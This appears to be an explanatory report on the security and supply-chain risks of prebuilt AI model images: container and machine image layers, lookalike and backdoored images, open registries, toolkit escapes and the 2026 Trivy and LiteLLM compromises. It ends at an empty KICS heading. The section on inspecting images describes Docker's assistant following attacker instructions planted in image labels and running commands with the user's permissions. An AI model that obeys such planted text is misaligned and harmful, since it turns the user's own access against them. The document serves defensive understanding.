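# Security and supply-chain risks of prebuilt AI model images

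## What is in a prebuilt AI model image?

A prebuilt AI model image is a ready-to-run package of the software that an AI model needs. It contains operating system files, libraries for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, a programming language with its add-on packages, and a server program that answers requests. Some images also include the model itself. Cloud providers, chipmakers, open-source projects and individuals publish these images, which users can download and start with a single command.

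A container image holds the files a program needs and uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs separate from each other. A machine image holds a whole virtual computer, including the kernel. Amazon calls its machine images Amazon Machine Images (AMIs).

Shipping software as a prebuilt image has mixed effects on security. A publisher with a competent security team will probably assemble the parts better than a hurried user would, and can fix a flaw once for everyone. But users also take on any mistakes or malicious code in the image, usually without having inspected its parts, and many other people may download the same image on the same day. The risk depends largely on what the image contains and who put it there.

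### From the operating system up to the weights

vLLM makes a good specimen. It is an open-source inference server, a program that loads a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and answers requests, and its maintainers publish an official container image of it.

A prebuilt AI model image starts with a Linux distribution without its kernel, which provides system libraries, command-line tools and a package installer. The GPU libraries are added on top. On NVIDIA hardware these are the libraries of CUDA, the company's platform for general computation on its GPUs. NVIDIA's *CUDA DL Release 26.02*, the release notes for one of its container images, lists Ubuntu 24.04 and CUDA 13.1.1, along with cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, cuDNN for neural-network operations and NCCL for traffic between GPUs. Publishers of AI software often start from an image of this kind. In 2025, a user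 posted a copy of vLLM's build recipe on the project's forum under *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version*. The recipe lets the builder choose the starting image, and the example in its comments is an NVIDIA CUDA image on Ubuntu.

The layer above CUDA contains Python and its packages. PyTorch does the numerical work, and the Transformers library supplies code for particular model designs. Transformers comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public site for sharing models. Both libraries bring in further packages, and the set keeps changing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) release notes for one machine image, *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.11 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260725* (2026), list 24 packages whose versions changed since the previous release, including a web library, the login modules and a file archiver. One package was downgraded from version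 4.11.0 to 4.4.0, which AWS explains is sometimes necessary for compatibility.

The next layer is the inference server, such as vLLM. To run fast, vLLM has to compile many small GPU programs, and according to the vLLM project, the compiled programs are incompatible with other versions of CUDA and PyTorch. Everything from CUDA up to the server therefore has to match, and upgrading one part can break the rest.

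The model weights are usually stored outside the image. In the example command in vLLM's *Using Docker*, the user specifies a model, such as Qwen3-0.6B, and connects a folder on the host machine that stores weights from Hugging Face. If the folder lacks the weights, the server downloads them when it starts. The command also passes the user's Hugging Face access token into the container, where any program running under the same user account can read it.

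The last component is the start-up configuration, which consists of a default command in the image and any options the user adds. When vLLM first starts, it also compiles parts of the model's code and caches the result. A fair amount of what runs was therefore never in the image. Two people with identical images can be running different models, and inspecting the image does not check either model's weights.

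### Layers, tags, digests and registries

A registry is a server from which programs such as Docker download images. Within a registry, a repository holds the versions of one image under a single name, and its publisher is the person or organisation whose account uploads images to it. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) counted 12.7 million public repositories on Docker Hub, the best-known registry.

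People build container images from a Dockerfile, a text file of instructions that Docker carries out from top to bottom. vLLM gives a two-line example for users who want audio support, which the official image omits because of licensing:

```
FROM vllm/vllm-openai:v0.11.0
RUN uv pip install --system vllm[audio]==0.11.0
```

The first line fetches the official image from the repository `vllm/vllm-openai` to use as the base image. The second line installs the audio packages, and Docker saves the changed files as a new layer, which is one part of an image's files. The new image consists of all of vLLM's layers plus this one, so a machine that already has the official image needs to download only the new layer. NVIDIA's model containers also share a common base, so NVIDIA promises that a user who has downloaded one will get the next one quickly, but the containers also share any flaws in that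 base.

The `v0.11.0` after the colon is a tag, a readable label. The publisher can ordinarily point it at different content at any time, even though it looks like a fixed version number, and so can an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account. The tag `latest` is meant to move. NVIDIA calls it a "floating tag" in its instructions for one current model and advises users who want reproducible deployments to pin an explicit version tag instead. That is safer than using `latest`, but a version tag can usually be repointed too.

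Only a digest is fixed, because it is a cryptographic fingerprint of the image's exact content, written as `sha256:` followed by a long string of characters. Each layer has its own digest. A short file called the manifest lists these digests, and the image's digest is the fingerprint of the manifest. Changing one byte in a layer therefore changes the layer's digest, the manifest and the image's digest. If the first line above used a digest instead of the tag, Docker would fetch exactly that content or fail. A digest doesn't show who made the content, but signatures are meant to.

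### Who supplies the kernel and the driver

A container uses the host machine's kernel. Part of a GPU driver runs inside the kernel, so the driver also has to come from the host. NVIDIA (2025) states in the README of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs, that the host needs the NVIDIA driver but not the CUDA toolkit. Sarus' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit*, from the documentation of a container engine for supercomputers, explains that the toolkit imports the GPU device and its driver into the container.

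An image's CUDA libraries must be compatible with the host's NVIDIA driver, so the image won't run on every machine. vLLM's CUDA 13 images normally require a driver of the R580 series or newer, which requires Linux kernel 4.15 or later. A compatibility mode also allows two older driver series, but only on some professional and data-centre GPUs.

A machine image contains the full software stack, down to the kernel and GPU driver. AWS's July 2026 image, for example, has Linux kernel 6.17 and NVIDIA driver 595.71.05, versions that AWS chose to go together. AWS pinned the kernel version in an earlier image, and the notes to that image give commands for unpinning it (AWS, 2025).

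| Part | vLLM's container image | AWS's PyTorch machine image |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | from the host | inside |
| GPU driver | from the host | inside |
| Operating system files | inside | inside |
| CUDA libraries | inside | inside |
| PyTorch | inside | inside |
| Inference server | inside | none listed; the user adds one |
| Weights | from the host's disk or a download at start | the user adds them |

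Containers and virtual machines also differ in how they are isolated. The host's kernel separates a container from everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel or a careless setting can let an attacker escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. An attacker who fully controls a virtual machine must still break the hypervisor to reach the others on the same computer. This mainly protects the other virtual machines, because the attacker already has access to any of the owner's data inside the compromised one.

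A container's isolation from its host depends on the options used to start it, and AI containers tend to be started with options that weaken it. vLLM's standard command gives the container access to the host's shared memory, because PyTorch uses shared memory to pass data between processes. Users can instead enlarge the container's own shared memory, which exposes less of the host. vLLM's main image runs by default as root, the account with full administrative rights, which vLLM says is for backward compatibility. The command for the Intel GPU version includes `--privileged`, which removes most of the separation between container and host.

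People often use both kinds of image together. AWS's machine image includes a container engine and the NVIDIA toolkit, so a user can start a virtual machine from one publisher's image and run another publisher's container inside it.

### The forms in current use

Cloud providers offer machine images like the AWS one, and AWS maintains several lines in parallel. For example, AWS's *Deep Learning Base AMI with Single CUDA (Ubuntu 22.04) 20260307* (2026) documents an image with an older Ubuntu, an older driver, CUDA 13.0, and no PyTorch among its major packages. Users can find the newest release in a line with a query that returns the current image's identifier. The query includes the word "latest", which, like a floating tag, refers to whichever release is current.

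Marketplaces also carry machine images from other publishers. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit known for its security configuration guides, lists images for AI work on AWS Marketplace. They come with GPU drivers and frameworks set up on an operating system that the Center has "hardened", meaning configured to its own guides. In *Secure Foundations for AI Workloads on AWS*, the Center says the images reduce misconfiguration and manual work. These claims are plausible, but they come from the seller and have no measurements to support them.

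Open-source projects publish official containers, as vLLM does on Docker Hub with separate versions for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs. Which image counts as official can change. Until 20 January 2026, users with AMD hardware would have used AMD's own vLLM image. vLLM has since published its own and marks AMD's as deprecated, so scripts that use the old name still depend on a publisher the project no longer recommends.

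Hardware vendors sell supported containers, and NVIDIA's NIM (NVIDIA Inference Microservices) is the main example. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes the language-model version as having three parts: a program that manages start-up and settings; a library that handles licences, picks a configuration to suit the GPU and downloads models; and vLLM, which serves the models. NVIDIA's "Day 0" containers give fast access to new models after testing on a smaller set of GPUs, while its "Certified" containers come with continuing security fixes and support.

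NIM containers are also either model-specific or model-free. NVIDIA describes model-specific containers as including curated weights, but its instructions for a current model have the user pull the weights after the image, into a cache on the host. A model-free container serves whatever model the user names at start. NVIDIA's registry page for it, *Model-Free NIM*, lists a compressed size of 10.91 GB and an update on 5 August 2026. NVIDIA recommends this form to companies with strict approval procedures because the security team can approve one container and then run many models in it without a new review for each, though this means the approval does not cover the models.

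Community groups also publish images. Substratus AI, which is separate from the vLLM project, published its own vLLM image on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry. The May 2024 version of substratusai's *vllm docker* gave a one-line command to run it. Volunteers also share recipes for building images. One in the NVIDIA forum thread *Run VLLM in Spark* merges a proposed change into vLLM's source code and installs pre-release packages on top. Readers can see these changes in the recipe, but they would be harder to find in a finished image.

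### Why people download instead of building

Each of these publishers could have released only a Dockerfile and left users to build the image themselves. The best evidence on how well that works comes from *ML in a Box* (Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,993 Dockerfiles from 392 public machine-learning projects on GitHub. The study excluded 190 that were only templates and tried to build the other 1,803 three times each on a single workstation.

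The successful builds took 8.84 minutes on average and produced images averaging 10.27 GB. A minority of very large images raises these averages, so they overstate the build time that downloading a prebuilt image usually saves. The median image was 5.69 GB and took 2.61 minutes to build. The median training image was 17.25 GB and took nearly 15 minutes, while the median inference image was 1.72 GB and took about one minute, so saving build time is little reason to download a prebuilt inference image.

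Images for serving large language models are much larger than that median, though. vLLM's documentation lists 6.93 GB for an image built on one of NVIDIA's server machines. A user on the project's forum, in *Current vLLM docker image size is 12.64Gb, how to reduce it?*, reported nearly twice that size for the image in use. NVIDIA's 10.91 GB is a compressed size, whereas Jebari and colleagues measured uncompressed images, so the actual difference in size is larger than these figures show.

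Of the 1,803 Dockerfiles, 1,064 (59%) did not build. Jebari and colleagues do not break the failures down by cause, and some may reflect their workstation. But old Dockerfiles are known to stop building over time because they fetch packages from servers that keep changing. In *Error when building docker image with version v0.10.2*, a vLLM user could not build a release from the project's own Dockerfile because the installer could not find the required Python 3.12 packages. A newer version of the Dockerfile worked. The finished image of that release already contained the packages, so someone who downloaded it would not have had this problem.

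Builders also have to rebuild images as their projects change. When an instruction or a copied file changes, Docker reuses the layers before that point and rebuilds the rest. In the study, 44.4% of more than a million recorded code changes to training and inference projects would have triggered a rebuild. Jebari and colleagues estimated from the recipes, without running the builds, that a typical rebuild would have repeated about 70% of the work. Storing weights in the image makes this worse, and some of the projects had moved them out for that reason. NVIDIA markets NIM to teams facing a similar burden, those without the time to follow a fast-moving field.

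The study measures how hard it is to build an image and did not survey people's reasons for downloading prebuilt ones. Still, build instructions that fail more than half the time are a strong reason to download a prebuilt image.

Building an image locally would still mean relying on software from strangers. In the images that built successfully, the base image made up only 16–21% of the bytes. The projects added the rest, and the largest added layers came from commands that mostly install software from elsewhere.

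### Whom the user of one image trusts

Suppose a user starts an AWS machine image, runs vLLM's official container inside it under the tag `latest`, and has it serve a Qwen model. That user relies on at least these parties:

- The vLLM maintainers, and anyone else who holds the credentials to their Docker Hub account.
- Docker, the company that operates Docker Hub and whose servers translate the tag into actual content.
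- Whoever controls the computers on which the image was built. Building from source does not always avoid them, since vLLM offers precompiled parts from its nightly builds as a way to save time.
- The publisher of the base image, and behind it the makers of the Linux distribution.
- The authors of PyTorch, Transformers and all the smaller Python packages, together with the operators of the package index that distributes them.
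- Hugging Face and the account that uploaded the weights, for a part of the system that is not in the image.
- Amazon, for the choice of kernel and driver underneath, and NVIDIA for the driver's code and the toolkit that connects it to the container.
- Any repackager in between. A NIM user, for example, trusts NVIDIA's start-up and management code in addition to vLLM and everything vLLM depends on.

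## How do people come to run a hostile image, and what can it reach?

Those parties all help deliver an image that the user meant to run, but people also end up running images that none of them made. On Amazon's cloud, an attacker can publish a machine image that a careless search will pick up. On Docker Hub, an attacker can upload an image named after a well-known product. If a company has left its own registry open to the internet, an attacker can overwrite the images in it. An attacker who steals a real publisher's account can also overwrite that publisher's images.

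### Searching Amazon's catalogue without naming an owner

Anyone with an AWS account can publish a machine image in Amazon's public catalogue. Programs that start virtual machines often look up an image's identifier there instead of storing it. Such a program sends Amazon a name pattern, receives a list of matching images and takes the newest. It can also limit the search to images from particular accounts by setting a field called the owner, but Amazon doesn't require this.

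The attack that exploits a missing owner comes from Datadog Security Labs' *whoAMI* (2025), a report by the research team of a cloud-monitoring company. It goes like this:

1. The victim's program asks for images whose names fit a pattern, such as Ubuntu 20.04 server images with any release date at the end. It doesn't specify an owner.
2. The attacker copies a genuine image, adds a backdoor and publishes the copy from their own account, under a name that fits the pattern.
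3. Amazon returns every match in the catalogue, including the attacker's.
4. The program sorts the list by date and takes the newest image, which is the attacker's.
5. The program starts a virtual machine from that image inside the victim's account.

The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and Amazon's search works as documented. AWS also lets the attacker share the image privately with one target account instead of making it public, so other users of the catalogue would never see it.

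Filling in the owner field stops the attack, because Amazon then leaves the attacker's image off the list even if its name fits the pattern. A user can enter their own account, a publisher's account number, Amazon's marketplace, or the word "amazon", which covered about 220 verified accounts in December 2024.

Datadog Security Labs found the mistake in roughly 1% of the organisations it monitors and inferred that it probably affects thousands of AWS accounts. This estimate is rough because Datadog's customers aren't a random sample of Amazon's. The researchers also found the mistake in public code in several languages and in a tool for starting virtual machines published by Amazon itself. AWS has since fixed the tool.

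AWS then let the researchers test its internal systems. They published two harmless, exact copies of official Amazon Linux images under names that fit the usual pattern, and their logs recorded tens of thousands of events in which AWS services used the copies. They reported this on 16 September 2024, and AWS fixed it three days later. In October AWS told them that the affected systems were non-production and had no access to customer data. The result is still striking because Amazon's own documentation warns about leaving the owner out.

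AWS also said its logs showed nobody using the technique except the authorised researchers. Outsiders can't check this, although AWS is best placed to know. The finding covers only this technique, and other researchers had found malicious images in the same catalogue in 2018 and 2020. *Amazon EC2 security*, a later Datadog guide by Mooney, describes a community image containing a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn digital coins for the attacker.

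In December 2024 AWS introduced the Allowed AMIs setting. The customer lists the accounts whose images it trusts, and AWS blocks images from all others throughout the customer's account. An audit mode reports those images without blocking them. With the setting on, a program that doesn't specify an image's owner can no longer pick up a stranger's image. The setting is optional, though, and Mooney still recommends that customers adopt it.

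Terraform is HashiCorp's widely used tool for describing cloud infrastructure in code. In November 2024, its AWS plug-in began warning users who request the newest image without filtering by owner. Version 6.0 of the plug-in, released in June 2025, turned that warning into an error that users can override. This helps Terraform users who have upgraded, but it does not affect Python or Go programs that make the same query directly.

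### Familiar names on Docker Hub

Docker Hub has no equivalent of the missing owner field, because an image's full name normally includes the account that published it, but users don't always check the account. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cites a 2022 report by the security company Sysdig in which 61% of all image downloads came from public repositories. Many of those downloads are made by scripts that may never have been reread.

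Some hostile images pass themselves off as familiar products. In *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub*, Morag (2025) reports finding 64 of them for Flare, a threat-monitoring company. They were uploaded between June and September 2021 under account names that were strings of hexadecimal characters. Each image's name ended with the name of a familiar product, such as MySQL, Nginx, Python or Jenkins. Each image contained a minimal Ubuntu-like system and a cryptocurrency miner, hidden in a folder named after the product. The image's default command started the miner, so the miner ran when a user ran the image.

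Docker Hub had recorded about 6.5 million downloads of these images, and no user had marked any of them as a favourite. Docker Hub counts every download, including repeats by the same machine, so the total doesn't show how many people were misled by the names. Morag took the lack of other activity as a sign of automated or deceptive use.

Attackers sometimes run hostile images on a victim's computer themselves, without deceiving a user. Morag also saw attackers use a different mining image against computers whose Docker control interface was open to the internet. An attacker who finds such an interface can make the computer download and run any image. Docker Hub is then just a convenient place to store the miner, and advice about choosing images carefully wouldn't help the victim.

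Ten newer images had AI-related names, including `ai-train`, `predict` and `tensor-train-vis`. They ran a miner and sent its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Docker Hub recorded 31,462 downloads for the ten, an average of about 3,100 each. That is unusually high for Docker Hub, where Kapelinski and colleagues found that 95% of repositories had fewer than a thousand downloads and the median had 62.

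Morag thinks the names were meant to attract developers who were experimenting with machine learning. This is plausible, but the names are the only evidence for it, and nothing shows who downloaded the images. The ten associated wallets received only about $5,200 to $6,300 over roughly four months. The miners produced Monero, which people mine mainly on ordinary processors, so the attackers may not have been after GPUs.

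### Counting the hostile images

The best-known count, 42 malicious images among 2.2 million, misleadingly combines two numbers from *Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub*, a 2020 paper by Liu, Ji and colleagues. They collected data on 2.2 million images but checked only about 20,000 community images for malware. Half were the latest images from the 10,000 most popular community repositories, and half were chosen at random from the rest. They found 17 malicious images, or about one in 1,200, then found 25 more by checking other images from the same repositories and accounts. They found none in Docker's 147 official repositories.

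Security companies have reported higher rates. Paganini (2020), in *A scan of 4 Million Docker images reveals 51% have critical flaws*, reported that the firm Prevasio found 6,432 "malicious or potentially harmful" images. According to SecurityWeek, 44% of these contained miners, which in many cases the developers openly disclosed. CNCF TAG Security, a security group within the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, summarizes Sysdig's scan in *Researchers at Sysdig find over 1650 malicious containers in public Docker Hub*. Miners were the largest category there too, but the scan also found many embedded secrets and tools for getting around network filters.

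| Scan | Images checked for malware | Flagged | Share | What the scan counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | about 20,000 community images | 17, before the follow-up | 0.09% | start-up programs that at least five antivirus products flagged |
| Prevasio, 2020 | 4 million | 6,432 | 0.16% | malicious or "potentially harmful", including openly declared miners |
| Sysdig, 2022 | over 250,000 unverified | 1,652 | about 0.7% | a broader mix, including embedded secrets |

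These rates don't show hostile images becoming more common between 2020 and 2022. Sysdig looked only at unverified images and used a broader definition, and either choice would raise its rate. Liu and colleagues used a narrow definition and examined only the programs that run when a container starts.

Their method would also miss an image that contains only an ordinary-looking download command and fetches its malware after it starts. Legitimate images often fetch things at run time, so the command wouldn't stand out. *Uncontained Danger* (2025) describes a system that starts images automatically and monitors their network traffic. Of the images the study evaluated, 13% depended on something outside the image. Some fetched it over unencrypted connections, which someone on the network path could tamper with.

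The security company JFrog found about 4.6 million Docker Hub repositories with no image in them. About 2.81 million of these carried malicious content, according to ITPro's *Three million Docker Hub repositories are being used to spread malware*. Docker (2024) pointed out that JFrog had found no malicious images. The malicious repositories were web pages with harmful links in their descriptions, which a visitor would have had to click. Because this was a spam campaign, the figure doesn't show how often downloaded images are hostile.

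More recent academic work has focused on the images that most affect the rest of the registry. According to Kapelinski and colleagues, the 2025 Dr. Docker study covered 12.1 million repositories and selected 33,952 influential images to scan for five kinds of threat, using a corporate antivirus product to identify malware. The study ranked images by how many others were built on them. That is a sensible way to find widely inherited problems, but it would tend to miss a lookalike miner that nobody uses as a base image. Kapelinski and colleagues scanned more images, 52,895, but none of their six tools is a malware scanner.

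Morag's 74 images can't be used to estimate a current rate either. The search that found them looked for the name of one mining program inside Docker Hub images, so it would have missed an image that contained only a backdoor. Miners probably dominate all of these counts partly because they are easy to recognise. An image that copied a user's access token once and then behaved normally would be much harder to find.

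### Private registries that accept strangers' uploads

A company that builds its own images usually keeps them in a private registry. For *Silent Sabotage*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public internet and found 8,817 registries that appeared to be private but required no login. About 71% of them (6,259) also seemed to accept uploads, which Oliveira and Fiser inferred from the servers' responses without uploading anything. The inference looks sound, because another researcher they cite managed to upload harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries.

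Oliveira and Fiser examined 3,579 registries in detail. They found 480 AI-related images, up from none in 2023, and extracted 1,453 different models from them. Some came from companies that sell traffic monitoring and face recognition to cities. An open registry therefore leaks a company's models even if nobody tampers with them.

Write access also lets an attacker replace a model. Oliveira and Fiser tried this in their own mock-up. The attacker downloads the image, extracts the model file, changes some of its weights or the network's structure, puts the file back, and uploads the altered image to the same registry. If the attacker reuses the old tag, the next server that requests that tag receives the altered model, but a server that requests the image by digest would not.

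Nearly half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks. An ONNX file stores its weights in readable form and has no built-in signature, so the program that loads it cannot detect an edit. An attacker can edit the weights so that only the model's responses to certain inputs change. A traffic camera might then misread particular licence plates and still pass a standard accuracy test.

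Oliveira and Fiser demonstrate this attack but don't report finding a model that someone else had altered. An attacker with write access could also add an ordinary backdoor to the image, which takes less skill and gives more control. An altered model might go unnoticed longer, though, because a search for malicious programs wouldn't find it.

The swap works only if the model is inside the image. If an image loads its weights from elsewhere, as vLLM's does, an attacker would have to tamper with the weights at their source. Oliveira and Fiser recommend storing models separately from images and signing them. Without signing, separate storage would mostly shift the risk to wherever the models are stored, since people also upload malicious models to public model sites.

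### What a hostile image can reach

A hostile machine image controls the whole virtual machine, including the kernel, from the moment it starts. The attacker can access anything the owner later copies onto that machine, including training data and passwords. Security software installed afterwards may be useless, because it relies on a kernel the attacker supplied.

The attacker may be able to reach beyond the machine through its cloud role. A role is a set of permissions that the owner attaches to a virtual machine, for example so that a training program can read data from cloud storage without a stored password. Programs on the machine, including a hostile one in the image, can request temporary credentials for that role from AWS. The attacker then has the role's permissions, which may range from reading one storage folder to administering the whole account. Mooney therefore advises companies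 to deal first with machines that combine a risky image with an overly broad role.

Companies often base an internal image on a public one, and employees then use the internal image for every new machine. Mooney notes that the internal image has the same flaws as the original. One bad choice could therefore affect every machine a company starts, and employees would have no reason to suspect an image from their own IT department.

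A container has less access by default, because it has its own file system, network connections and list of running programs, and Docker withholds the most dangerous kernel powers. Start-up options can undo each of these restrictions. Liu and colleagues examined the start commands suggested in the descriptions of 86,204 Docker Hub repositories and counted 81,294 options that weaken isolation. Just over half affected the network, and most of the others gave the container access to the host's files.

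An attacker can exploit such options without any malware. Liu and colleagues built an image whose suggested command shared one of the host's folders with the container, which then copied the user's files from that folder to an outside code repository. Docker Hub accepted suggested commands of this kind. The researchers removed the dangerous options immediately and ran the attack only on their own machines. In their survey of 106 security researchers and software engineers, nearly 90% said they ran suggested commands exactly as given. The respondents included the researchers' colleagues and classmates, and the survey is several years old, so the exact percentage is not very reliable.

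People who run AI models have good reason to accept such options, because genuine AI images need some of them. A fake vLLM image could be published with vLLM's own standard command, which gives the container the user's Hugging Face token and access to a shared model folder, and an experienced user would see nothing odd in it. The image could use the token to download the user's private models. Docker also lets a container write to a shared folder unless the user makes it read-only, so the fake image could alter weights that a genuine vLLM container loads later.

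A container can normally connect to the internet, and often to other machines on the same internal network. A hostile one can use this access to send out stolen data and look for poorly protected databases. On a cloud machine, it may also be able to request the machine's role credentials, depending on how the owner has set up the network.

GPUs are valuable to an attacker because they are expensive to rent, and a hostile image with GPU access can use them at the victim's expense. If the image poses as an inference server, the data may be worth more than the hardware. An inference server handles every prompt and answer. A hostile one could copy or change them, and a user getting sensible replies would have little reason to check.

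### Escaping through NVIDIA's container toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects a container to the host's GPU, runs on the host with administrative rights and handles files and settings from the image. A mistake in handling them can let a hostile image take over the host, even if the user chose careful start-up options.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw of this kind in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which NVIDIA disclosed in September 2024 as CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked a file path inside the container before using it, but a specially made image could change where the path led between the two steps. The toolkit would then attach the host's file system to the container. From there the attacker could reach the container engine's control interface and start a new container with full rights over the host. NVIDIA's first fix, in version 1.16.2, was incomplete, and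 the company released another in version 1.17.4 in February 2025.

In July 2025 NVIDIA fixed a different flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz had also found and named NVIDIAScape. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host. The helper took environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) from the image. One of these variables makes a program load an extra code library first, so a hostile image could make the helper run the attacker's library with administrative rights on the host. Version 1.17.8 contains the fix.

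In both cases the attacker only needed to get an image started on a GPU machine with a vulnerable toolkit. If a company runs only its own images, an attacker would have to trick it into starting a hostile one. A cloud service that runs customers' containers on shared GPU machines is more exposed, because an attacker can sign up and supply the image. An escape there could expose other customers' models and data. If the service gives each customer a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container is still inside their own virtual machine.

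### Inspecting an image with an AI assistant

For a time, asking an AI assistant about an image before running it was also risky. Docker's assistant, Ask Gordon, could read an image's labels, the short notes that publishers attach to describe it. Noma Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that the assistant would follow instructions that an attacker had written into a label, according to The Hacker News. The assistant passed the instructions to a gateway that connects it to other tools, and the tools carried them out with the user's own Docker permissions. This let attackers run commands on cloud and command-line systems, and collect details of the user's containers, settings and network in Docker's desktop application. Docker fixed the flaw, which Noma named DockerDash, in version 4.50.0 of Docker Desktop in November 2025. The same release fixed a related flaw, found by Pillar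 Security, in which the hostile instructions were in a repository's description on Docker Hub.

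## What happens when a trusted publisher's image is poisoned?

Many of the hostile images described so far worked because people didn't check who had published them. Checking would not have helped in four attacks in 2026, because each attacker stole a real publisher's credentials and released malware under that publisher's name. Two of the attacks hit the security scanners Trivy and KICS, and the other two hit LiteLLM, a program that many AI applications use to reach language models.

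The damage from such an attack depends largely on the exposure window, the time between when the malicious version is published and when it is removed. It also depends on how many systems automatically fetch the newest version during that time.

### Trivy, 19 to 23 March

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for publicly catalogued flaws in images and other software. Companies often run it inside a build pipeline, the automated system that assembles, tests and publishes their software. A pipeline needs passwords and access keys, so a malicious scanner running in one can often read them.

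Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how attackers broke into Aqua's build system. At 18:24 UTC on 19 March, they used stolen credentials to push a malicious image to Aqua's Docker Hub repository with the tags `0.69.4` and `latest`. Because the credentials were valid, Docker could not tell these uploads from Aqua's ordinary ones.

Aqua deleted the image tagged `0.69.4` less than four hours later, but the attackers still had access. At 03:26 the next morning they pointed `latest` at malicious content again, and on 22 March they uploaded versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), and researchers at Socket, a company that inspects software packages for malware, identified both as malicious. Aqua deleted them at 01:26 on 23 March. Docker puts the exposure window at a little over three days, ending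 at 01:36 that day. It learned of the problem at around 08:00, after the images had been deleted.

The attackers' return explains why Docker advises revoking every credential at once before issuing replacements. If a publisher replaces them one by one, the attacker may still have a working credential to steal the new ones with.

The malware looked for cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for pushing images to a registry. Some common ways of running Trivy give its container access to the host's Docker control interface. Docker says anyone who ran the malicious image that way should treat the whole host as compromised.

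Another vulnerability scanner would have had no basis for flagging the malicious Trivy. These scanners compare an image's components with a catalogue of known flaws, and the attackers did not exploit a flaw in Trivy's code. Docker has not said how many people downloaded the images, but LiteLLM is one known victim of the wider Trivy compromise.

### LiteLLM, 24 March

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway. An application sends it requests in one format, and it translates them for more than 100 language models from different companies. The security company Wiz reports in *Three's a Crowd* (2026) that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, based on its own data. People can install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site for Python packages, or run its official container image.

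LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy to check for security problems. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the pipeline's script installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying a checksum, a fingerprint that would have exposed a changed file. The pipeline therefore picked up the malicious version 0.69.4 automatically. The official Python advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), says this exposed a token, which the attacker then used to upload new releases of LiteLLM.

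Two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appear to have gone straight to PyPI without passing through the project's own release process. Version 1.82.7 contained the malware in the gateway's code. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if the user never opened LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords and keys, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers, by starting a container with high privileges on every machine, as ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* describes.

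Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, identified the tampering after the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). He found no matching release on GitHub. The public bug report drew at least 196 comments, and StepSecurity found that most were automated filler such as "Worked like a charm". StepSecurity thinks the attackers were trying to bury the warning, as they had done during the Trivy attack.

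Published accounts disagree about how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages went live at 10:39 UTC and stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Wiz gives a similar time for the block, 11:25, but puts publication at around 08:30, which would make the window nearly three hours. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) also gives that length. LiteLLM's script for finding affected build jobs searches from 08:00, so a cautious user should check the longer period.

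LiteLLM confirms on its own page that the official container image was unaffected, saying that the image's build pins its dependencies to exact versions and doesn't use the compromised PyPI packages. LiteLLM later compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding source code. The newest official image in that range was 1.82.3, so neither malicious version appears to have had an official image. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) adds that Veria Labs, an outside security firm, reviewed the check of the last 20 versions. The claim is fairly solid, although most of the evidence comes from the company that was attacked.

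People who built their own images had no such protection. An image built during the window would have included the malware if its Dockerfile installed LiteLLM without naming a version. The malware could also arrive through another package that depended on LiteLLM. Apache Airflow (2026), which makes software for scheduling data jobs, reported that its own images and packages were unaffected. It recommends using its constraint files, which list approved versions of every dependency, to prevent such attacks.

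### How many organisations did the March theft expose?

For more than four months nobody could say which organisations had installed the malicious packages. On 11 August the security company CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines were affected. CloudSEK based its estimate on stolen data the attackers had left in public, according to the blogger paddo's *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (2026). Press reports named NVIDIA, Samsung, Cisco and Siemens among the organisations.

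Another company, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The two totals are close, but this is weak confirmation because the companies may have worked from the same data.

The number of pipelines is harder to believe, at least as a count of separate systems that installed the malware. Snyk puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 3.4 million downloads a day, or roughly 94,000 in 40 minutes, and some of those would have been older versions. Even three hours of normal traffic would be only about 425,000 downloads. The estimate may include pipelines whose details appeared in files stolen from fewer machines, and other thefts by the same group may also have contributed to it.

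The estimated number of organisations is more plausible, but it counts those whose data the attackers probably held, and appearing in a stolen archive doesn't mean that anyone used the credentials.

### Checkmarx KICS, 22 April

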